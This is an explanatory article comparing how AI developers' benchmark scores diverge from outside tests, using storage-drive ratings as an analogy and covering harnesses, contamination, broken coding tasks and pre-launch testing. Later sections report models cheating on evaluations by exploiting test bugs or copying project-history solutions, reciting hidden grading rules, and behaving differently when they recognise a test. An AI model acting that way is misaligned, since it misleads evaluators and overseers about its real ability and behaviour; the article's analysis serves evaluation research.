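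### The gap in storage terms

A gap of 5 points can't be compared directly with the gap in the storage figures, because a percentage score stops at 100 while IOPS have no upper limit. KitGuru measured 27% of Samsung's read rating, so the published number was 3.7 times the measured one. A model that really scores 60% cannot appear to score 3.7 times as much.

Error rates allow a fairer comparison, because they can double or triple even when the score itself has little room to move. The same 5 points can mean very different things:

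| Outside score | Developer's score | Errors, outside | Errors, developer | Outside errors ÷ developer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 45% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 75% | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap in Epoch AI's comparison, although Llama 4 Maverick's is larger in percentage points. Gemini gets 13.6% of the questions wrong by Google's figure and 15.2% by Epoch AI's. Someone correcting every wrong answer would have about 12% more to correct than they would expect from Google's score.

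The nine data-centre drives that Haas and colleagues tested in steady state are the closest storage equivalent to Epoch AI's eight models. The drives' measured write IOPS ranged from a third below the advertised figures to a fifth above. The models' errors ranged from 12% more than the published scores implied to 5% fewer. By this rough comparison, AI developers' scores are at least as accurate as the ratings of data-centre drives, and both are much closer to outside results than consumer drives' peak figures are.

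AI scores are still sensitive to settings. Reviewers of consumer drives often choose everyday settings on purpose, so their results fall far below the maker's. CAISI instead uses the settings the developer recommends. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that tells the model how to lay out its answer. With this prompt, the model scored 98.6% on one set of exam problems. CAISI reports that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without it. If those are percentage points, the error rate would rise from 1.4% to between about 6% and 11%, or roughly five to eight times as many wrong answers. A customer who didn't know about the prompt would get the lower score, and comparing CAISI's figure with Z.ai's would not reveal this.

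## Finding out why two scores for one model differ

Suppose a developer reports 75% for a model and an outside tester gets 60%. One of them may have made a mistake, or both scores may be correct but come from slightly different tests. It helps to consider six possible explanations in this order.

| Possible cause | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| 1. Different versions of the model | Exact checkpoint names from both parties, or a run of both checkpoints in one harness |
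| 2. Different tasks | Both task lists, and both scores recalculated on the tasks they share |
| 3. Different settings | New runs that change one setting at a time |
| 4. Random variation | Repeated runs by each party |
| 5. A fault in the outside test | The model's raw answers, including empty and cut-off ones |
| 6. Misreporting by the developer | The developer's own records of its run |

This order of checks mostly saves money. Comparing versions and task lists may take only careful reading, while testing the settings requires new runs. Repeats come later because repeating a run with the wrong settings only measures the wrong setup more precisely. But if the gap is small and the test is short, the tester should check for chance first, since it may explain the whole gap. A tester who has the raw answers should also read a few of them before paying for anything. Misreporting comes last because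 an outsider can't distinguish a false score from one that differs for one of the other reasons.

### A worked example with four scores

A gap between two scores can have several causes at once, such as different checkpoints and different harnesses. To separate the effects of these two, a tester needs four scores, one for each checkpoint in each harness. For example, a developer might get 75% with a pre-release checkpoint in its own harness, while an outside tester gets 60% with the released checkpoint in another harness. Swapping the harnesses would give the other two scores.

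| | Developer's harness | Outsider's harness | Points lost by changing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release checkpoint | 75% | 69% | 6 |
| Released checkpoint | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Points lost by changing checkpoint | 5 | 9 | |

There are two ways to get from 75% to 60%:

checkpoint first, then harness: 5 + 10 = 15 points

harness first, then checkpoint: 6 + 9 = 15 points

So the harness accounts for 6 points if it is changed first and 10 if it is changed second. If the effects of the two changes simply added up, the released checkpoint would score 75 − 5 − 6 = 64% in the outsider's harness. It scores 60%, and the other 4 points are the interaction, the extra drop from making both changes together. An interaction like this could arise if the developer had trained the released checkpoint to rely on tools that only the developer's harness provides. The clearest report lists 5 points for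 the checkpoint alone, 6 for the harness alone and 4 for the interaction. Someone who needs just two numbers can split the interaction equally, which gives 7 points to the checkpoint and 8 to the harness.

An interaction is harder to measure than a gap between two scores because it combines the random errors of four. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an interaction of 4 points could just about be luck. Averaging four runs of each combination would halve the interaction's standard deviation to 1 point.

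Outsiders can rarely fill in the whole table. They can run the released checkpoint in the developer's harness if the developer has published that harness, but only the developer has the pre-release checkpoint. Without the 69% score, the tester would measure a loss of 5 points from the checkpoint and 10 from the harness. These add up to 15, so the tester would have no sign of the interaction.

Real interactions can be much larger. Batzner and colleagues' collection includes these scores for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. CORE-Agent is a harness made for the benchmark, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

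| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

A tester using only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus had got worse, while one using only Claude Code would conclude that it had got much better. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, which means that switching harness changed the older model's score by about 4 tasks and the newer model's by 16. The first difference could be chance, but the second almost certainly isn't, so no fixed correction for the harness would work for both models.

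### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The gap between OpenAI's score of over 25% for o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch AI's 10% probably has several causes. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December 2024 that o3 had reached the higher score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation for each answer. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the public version within days of its release in April 2025.

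Two scores published under one model's name may come from different versions of it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. The released version could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the December model scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with far more. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Some of that drop may be specific to these puzzles, because OpenAI said it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the December model's training and had not trained the released model on it directly.

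The problems were different too. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI used a later set of 290 problems and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 problems solved. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the additional ones, its score would have been:

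45 ÷ 290 = 15.5%

Epoch AI's result was about 5 points lower still, so on that assumption the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. Chance cannot explain it either. Even if the two sets were unrelated random samples of similar problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, and the gap is four times that.

The settings are the most likely cause, and the best evidence is a second score that OpenAI published in December. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that the o3 announcement contained one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. If both came from the same model, the settings alone accounted for a difference of about 15 points. The lower score also matched Epoch AI's April result. Glazer did not know what the higher score meant, but suggested it might reflect extra computation, tools, a better harness or a majority vote.

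The unknown entry in the four-score table is the released model's score at the aggressive settings. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 did not offer that much computation, so no outsider could measure that score.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained its models on the benchmark's solutions, partly because it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see their solutions, apart from a holdout set. But if OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the released model should probably have done well too. The fairer complaint is that people remembered the "over 25%" score, although no customer could obtain it. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a later livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, which could cause "disparities"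 on benchmarks.

### Drives that changed after the reviews

An outsider's test of the product on sale can still give a misleading score if the maker later changes the product. *An Update to Kingston SSDNow V300* (Vättö, 2014) reported that Kingston had sent reviewers drives with fast Toshiba flash and later switched to slower Micron flash without telling anyone. In a reader's tests, sequential read speed for incompressible data fell from about 475 megabytes per second to 170. Kingston told Vättö that it had considered giving the new version a different name, such as V305, but had decided against it.

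Gamers Nexus' *Let's Settle This* describes a proper version check. The reviewer bought a V300 from a shop and compared it with the original review sample on the same computer, after preparing both drives the same way. Copying 10.3 gigabytes of music and films took about 100 seconds on the review sample and 170 on the shop-bought drive. Windows started equally fast on both, so the change mattered a lot for copying large files but hardly at all for startup.

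Tom's Hardware's *Unsavory Flash Swap* found that Crucial did something similar in 2021, replacing the flash in its P2 drive with a cheaper type that stores more bits in each cell while keeping the same name and model number. The new drive copied files at about a quarter of the original's speed, and its sustained write speed fell to 40 megabytes per second, slower than most hard disks.

The maker's specification was still accurate. Crucial had allowed for the slower flash from the start and rated the 500-gigabyte model at up to 940 megabytes per second for writes, while the reviewers' sample had exceeded 1,800. Kingston also told Gamers Nexus that the changed V300 still met its original IOPS ratings. In both cases, the independent reviews had become wrong. Tom's Hardware added a warning to its original P2 review in August 2021, but a buyer who had already read it would have had no reason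 to go back.

The owner of a V300 can look up its firmware number, which was 505A on the original and 506A or 521A on the slower version. Nobody can check a hosted model this way, so an outside tester should record the exact model name and the date of every run, and repeat a sample of the tasks before relying on an old score.

### Tasks that match only by name

The benchmark may also have changed between the two scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and another 12 that were removed. The changes affected 19 of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. A model's scores from May and July 2026 therefore come from different tests, even if both are labeled FrontierMath.

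Two tests can also use the same task numbers for different tasks. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on three open models and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. For Entity-Matching, a benchmark that uses pairs of product listings, the official test and the repeat each had 1,000 examples with identical ID numbers but no examples in common. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same random selection procedure picked different products. The tester has to compare the text of the tasks to catch this.

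The same exercise shows what ordinary random variation looks like. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched. The other 8% may look like a fault, but HELM runs this test at a temperature that makes answers vary. Suppose a weak model has a 4% chance of answering each question correctly. Two independent runs will agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong:

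0.04² + 0.96² ≈ 92%

The two runs can still have almost identical totals, since some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If every change is in the same direction, chance is a poor explanation. The actual comparison was slightly uneven because HELM had stored one answer per question and the repeat run had five.

### When the outside tester is wrong

HELM officially recorded a score of zero on one reasoning test for Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, because all of its recorded answers were empty. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, and the test's settings cut off everything from the first line break onwards. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model on their own equipment, they got real answers, which earned a low score above zero. HELM is independent of Pythia's developer, but that did not prevent the mistake. Anyone who had opened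 the file of answers would have noticed it immediately.

A grader can also reject correct answers. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis changed its grading of multiple-choice questions to accept answers worded as "The best answer is A". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the change raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the firm's Intelligence Index from 36 to 43, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50. Scout's earlier score had been much too low because of how the model phrased its answers.

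Missing answers force the tester to make a choice that can matter more than anything the model does. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got about 30 of them right. Depending on how the tester treats the rest, the score is:

missing answers ignored: 82%

missing answers counted as wrong: about 30%

ARC Prize left both figures off its leaderboard. It had noticed that earlier answers were more often correct, so the 37 answered puzzles were probably the easier ones, which would make 82% too high. The 30% figure counted missing answers as failures of reasoning, when the cause may have been time limits or a faulty connection. At medium effort, where only 7 answers were missing, ARC Prize counted them as wrong and published a score of 53%.

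Even a test without mistakes can understate a model's ability if the harness is weak. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in each of two widely used harnesses but 36.6% in Cocoa Agent, the benchmark's own. Cocoa Agent also cost $2.30 a task, against $0.70 for the cheaper of the other two. An outsider who chose the benchmark's own harness, which seems the natural choice, would have made GPT-5.4 look less capable and three times as expensive.

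The storage counterpart is a test computer that is too slow for the drive. Gamers Nexus converted a video on each of the two V300 drives, and both conversions took the same time because the work depended mainly on the processor and memory. A reviewer who ran only that test would have reported that the change of flash made no difference.

To find such a limit, a storage tester can put a faster drive in the same computer. If the result doesn't improve, the computer is limiting it. An AI tester can likewise try a better harness and see whether the score rises. But while a drive has a top speed that a fast enough computer will reach, an AI tester can't be sure that no better harness exists. So an outside score from an agent test is best read as a minimum for what the model can do, provided the model didn't cheat.

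### Differences between hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies offer access to the same model on their own computers. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each, and found that every model's score differed between hosts.

The causes were mostly mundane. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers or cut them off early, in some cases because their real limit on answer length was lower than the advertised one. One model, gpt-oss 120B, needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) to perform at its best on this test, and several hosts do not allow that many. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's hosting service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, the effort setting was lost on the way, so the model performed the same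 at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This is stricter than how it handles failures in the scores it normally publishes, and a patient customer might get better results. But a tester who looks only at the final score could realistically end up counting failed requests as wrong answers too.

The hosts had the most trouble with new models. They ran GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for outside testers, because readers want their scores soon after a launch, when the hosts are least reliable. The obvious source for a reference score is the developer's own service, but a tester with secret questions may not want to send them there. Epoch AI says testers have to experiment with other hosts until they can reproduce a known score,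 which takes a lot of work.

Three quick checks would catch many of these faults. The tester can count the errors and empty answers, see whether many answers stop at exactly the same length, and confirm that the model writes more at high effort than at low effort.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the question of misreporting

When people complained about Llama 4's uneven quality in April 2025, Meta blamed the companies hosting it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that the public versions would need several days to get "dialed in". Epoch AI's later findings about new models make this a reasonable explanation for the uneven quality, but it did not explain the biggest discrepancy.

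Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That rating put Maverick in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that, according to Meta's fine print, the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

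Here the difference between versions explains most of the difference in scores, because both versions were rated on the same site by the same voting method. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were longer and full of formatting and emoticons. When LMArena applied its statistical correction for style, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often have very close ratings, so the change in rank exaggerates the drop.

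Meta also tested many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena, counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the launch, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. It also reports that LMArena let companies test models privately without publishing the results. Even if all 27 models had been equally good, the highest rating would have been about two standard deviations too high by chance. The audit does not show that Meta chose its advertised version this way, but readers of the 1417 rating could not rule it out.

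Critics also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers, which Al-Dahle called "simply not true". The experimental version on LMArena isn't evidence of this, because people's votes have no answer key to memorise. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond score for the released Maverick was within 3 points of Meta's, so Meta's published score seems to describe the model people could download. The close match doesn't refute the accusation, though, because memorised answers would have raised both scores.

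Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the results in a Financial Times interview that other outlets covered in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. This goes further than Meta's admission, which concerned only LMArena. LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms. He did not say which other scores were affected, and his reported remarks do not support the claim that Meta trained on test answers.

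Whether this counts as misreporting depends on how much weight one gives to disclosure in a footnote. Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, and The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena tightened those rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The rating was genuine, but it was for a model that customers could not get. The independent researcher Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the second place and had missed the fine print, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

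Accusing a developer of inventing a score would take much stronger evidence. As with a drive's rating, an outsider would have to repeat the original test exactly and still get a lower result, often enough to rule out chance. Even then, the developer might have made an honest mistake, as HELM did with Pythia, and an outsider could tell a mistake from an invented score only by checking the model's answers that the developer had stored.

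## What repeating the same test cannot correct

Epoch AI's agreement with Meta on Llama 4 could not rule out memorised answers, and every re-run has the same limit. A re-run can show that a score is reproducible, which means that someone else can get the same number. It can't show that the score is valid, which means that the number measures what readers think it measures. Subtraction shows why:

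developer's score = ability + shared error + developer's own error

outsider's score = ability + shared error + outsider's own error

difference = developer's own error − outsider's own error

Shared error is anything in the test that affects both parties' scores equally, so comparing the scores cannot reveal it. Suppose a model can do 60% of the work that a benchmark represents, and faults in the benchmark add 15 points. Two careful testers might get 75% and 76%, and their agreement would not show that both scores are about 15 points too high.

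### Contamination

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from much of the web, where people copy and discuss public benchmarks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect this in base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. One even reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

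ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Normal average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Drop (points) |
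|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But 68.6 is not its true score either, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% normally and 17.2% with the leaked questions marked wrong, which makes it possible to work out how it did on each group:

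leaked questions: (91.2 − 17.2) ÷ 80.1 ≈ 92% correct

other questions: 17.2 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 86% correct

If the questions the model didn't write out from memory were new to it and as hard as the rest, memorisation raised its GSM8K score by about 5 points. But the model may have memorised some of those questions too, in which case its 86% score on them is also inflated.

A better estimate needs questions that the model cannot have seen. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the new set. MaxxBench, a more recent test, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to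 68.0%. Rewording questions can also lower scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost 7.0 points on average when researchers replaced the direct wording of 100 MMLU questions with indirect references.

Some of these drops may occur because the altered task is harder. A tester can allow for this by also running an older model that was trained before either set of questions existed. Suppose a new model falls from 90% on the old questions to 78% on the new ones, and the older model falls from 70% to 66%. The added difficulty seems to lower scores by about 4 points, so the other 8 points of the new model's drop probably come from familiarity with the old questions. This estimate is rough because harder questions may not lower both models' scores by the same amount.

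*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites studies showing that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a test question is free of overlap with training data. A new question may, for instance, closely resemble an old one. The studies also show that the same overlap can affect models differently.

Models can also learn a benchmark's grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Schaeffer and Räuker) reports that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, although nobody had given it those rules. Its predecessor never did. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices. It might have guessed these, since textbooks give standard ranges. It is harder to explain why Kimi K3.1 kept applying remembered rules after researchers edited tasks to contradict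 them. A customer whose instructions differ from the benchmark's could get worse work because of what the model remembers.

### Secret questions

Benchmark makers can keep questions out of training data by not publishing them. The multilingual benchmark in *M-GATE* (2026) has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and publishes only sample questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing the design, including what the makers want to measure and their evidence that the scores measure it. The owner of the SAT, an American college admission test, likewise keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

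Secrecy may also discourage developers from preparing narrowly for a test. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which a person doesn't know which of two sets of weights will determine their reward. The person spreads their effort over several measures instead of concentrating on one.

Anyone testing a hosted model has to send every question in full to the company that runs it, and the company could store the questions. This makes a test harder to keep secret from an AI company than from students, who remember only part of an exam. Each re-run exposes the questions again, so frequent outside testing can make the private question sets it depends on less useful over time.

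Keeping questions private also prevents the public from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove a large share of them in 2026. Truong and colleagues also point out that a company that runs a private benchmark and sells services to developers has a conflict of interest, because it could shape the test to favour its clients. But publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them properly, as the history of SWE-bench shows. Private questions seem better for a score that people will use to choose between models, provided that someone other than the owner can inspect them. The owner could also publish each batch once it has a replacement.

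### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

On SWE-bench Verified, a model succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests that were written to check the original programmer's repair. These tests can reject a correct repair that differs from the original. In one task, they require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed:

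82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of all tasks

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Further faults among the other 362 tasks would lower the 83.6% limit.

OpenAI counted 31 cases in which GPT-5.2 passed a task that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that a later release of the software had added it. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original repairs or exact details of task descriptions. Such contamination helps most on the defective tasks, because an overly strict test fails a model that finds its own solution and passes one that has memorized the original.

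OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reason, an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

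The faults ran in both directions. Some tests rejected correct work, while others accepted incomplete work. By then the top pass rate had reached 80.3%, which is more than a model could score on the sound tasks alone:

tasks passed: 0.803 × 731 ≈ 587

sound tasks, by the agents' count: 731 − 200 = 531

broken tasks passed: at least 587 − 531 = 56

The engineers counted at least 105 such passes. Lax tests would explain some of them. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

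OpenAI has an interest in which coding benchmarks people trust, and The Stack reports that the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week as the audit. But the tasks OpenAI examined are public, so others can check its judgement.

Outside testing under common settings would not have removed these faults. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran every model on the same 731 tasks with the same setup. This is the reform suggested by the storage analogy, and it should make the scores easier to compare, but the test still included the broken tasks. Artificial Analysis instead dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

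The remedy is to check the tasks themselves, preferably before anyone publishes a score. AI agents make this less work, but OpenAI's agents labelled fewer tasks broken than its engineers did, so human reviewers are still useful. OpenAI also wants experienced programmers to write tasks for testing models, because project records were not designed for that purpose.

### Three results from one evaluation

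A model can pass a test without doing the work by copying a solution from the project's history. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, which left METR without a usable result.

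METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes people, runs the model on tasks of many lengths, and fits a curve to the success rates. A time horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean the model works for 11 hours, or that it can do any job a person could finish in that time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
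|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. One reason is that the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can determine where the curve crosses 50%.

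None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for defeating the test. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it could also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck.

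METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. Another laboratory that followed its standard method would probably get about 11 hours again, and one that trusted the automatic grades would get a far higher figure. Neither repeat would show which number describes the model. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it had to base this partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

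Testers can limit the damage from cheating by reading what the model did, deciding in advance how to score attempts that cheat, and publishing the result under each scoring rule, as METR did. They should also report the exact instructions they gave the model, since METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The human completion times used to calculate time horizons are another source of shared error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models in the same way can therefore make the absolute horizons wrong while barely changing the trend.

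METR has since changed the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports its next set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. Re-running the older tasks, which a program could grade, would not have revealed that weakness.

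### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour can mislead if the model acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, measures how often Meta's model Muse Spark showed signs of this suspicion. Another language model read Muse Spark's reasoning and flagged such signs in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, according to the report's summary.

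The detailed section gives lower figures, 17.6% for public benchmarks and 1.0% for internal ones. These are averages of the rates on individual benchmarks, so a benchmark with 100 samples counts as much as one with 9,131. If every sample counts equally, the averages from the detailed table are about 10% and 1%. Two versions of DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will deceive, had rates near 36% and account for much of the public average.

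The gap between public and internal tests remains large however one calculates it. It may exist because Muse Spark's training data included discussions of the public benchmarks, or because Meta's internal scenarios look more realistic. The two sets of tests also cover different behaviours, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a benchmark.

Meta found a statistically significant difference in behaviour on 3 of 20 evaluations. The largest was on AbstentionBench, where the right response is often to decline to answer. Muse Spark declined correctly 82% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 57% when it did not. Even if the suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have had only a small effect on the overall score, because it appeared in 8.5% of samples:

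0.085 × 25 points ≈ 2 points

Recognising the test may not have caused the difference, because an obvious trick question is easier both to recognise as a test and to decline. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Meta treats its recognition rates as a lower bound.

These results concern honesty, obedience to instructions and similar behaviour. They do not show that Muse Spark's scores in science or programming are too high, since recognising a mathematics exam does not give a model the answers. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but Meta found no credible evidence of this in its chemical and biological tests. The concern is that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A re-run would use the same recognisable scenarios and probably produce the same good behaviour.

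More realistic scenarios would help, as would comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion. Outsiders may be unable to make that comparison. Meta, for example, could not make it for its competitors' models because it lacked access to their full reasoning.

### What storage testers changed

If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers, a problem known as contamination, asking it the same questions again will not remove its advantage. The closest equivalent in storage is a cache large enough to hold everything that a short test writes, but a tester can expose the cache by writing until it is full. A cache also speeds up an owner's small file copies, whereas a memorised answer is useless to a customer with a different question.

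Outside testers got more valid results by changing the test. They wrote to drives for hours instead of repeating short tests on erased drives, and discovered how much the drives slow down. SNIA then made steady state part of its procedure.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be to require two scores, one on the public tasks and one on unseen tasks of similar difficulty. The drop between them would correspond to a drive's drop in speed from fresh to steady state. Buyers could then see how much of a score might depend on familiarity with the public tasks, as server buyers can see how much of a drive's speed will last.

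This would be harder to maintain than SNIA's rule. A storage tester can generate new random data with almost no effort, and a procedure written in 2010 can still slow down a drive made in 2026. New AI tasks need skilled authors and stop being new once testers have used them. AI testing also has no counterpart to the five-round criterion used to decide when a drive has settled, so testers would have to judge whether tasks are new enough and equally hard.

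New tasks would deal only with contamination. They might contain more defects than old ones because fewer people have checked them. A model could also still exploit a weak grader. An AI version of the rule would therefore also need reviewers to inspect the tasks and read a sample of the model's attempts. Storage tests need little such review because a drive that completes a write has done what the test requires.

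Some buyers could do part of this themselves. A company with a few hundred finished jobs that it has never published can test models on those jobs, which the models are unlikely to have seen. The jobs resemble its future work more closely than any public benchmark does, and its staff know what a good result looks like. As with Lockwood's whole-application tests of storage, the score would mean little to anyone else, but the company would learn how well a model does the work it needs done.

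## Arranging outside tests: access, money and the right to publish

Once a model is on sale, companies can test it on their own unpublished tasks. The scores in a launch announcement are harder to check in time, because the developer produces them before anyone else can buy the model. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test the model at that stage, and any conditions the developer attaches determine how useful the resulting report is.

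### A plan for testing before launch

A proposal from May 2026 would have outsiders produce all the benchmark scores that developers announce with a new model. It has four steps.

1. At least a week before release, the developer gives an outside tester access to a checkpoint that is almost the same as the one it will sell.
2. The developer tells the tester which benchmarks to run.
3. The tester runs them under standard settings. If the developer prefers its own harness or tools, the tester runs those as well and reports both scores.
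4. The tester publishes the results at launch, as it promised to do beforehand.

The testers would ideally be non-profits funded by developers, governments and donors. No tester would depend on a single funder, and developers would hold no seats on the testers' boards.

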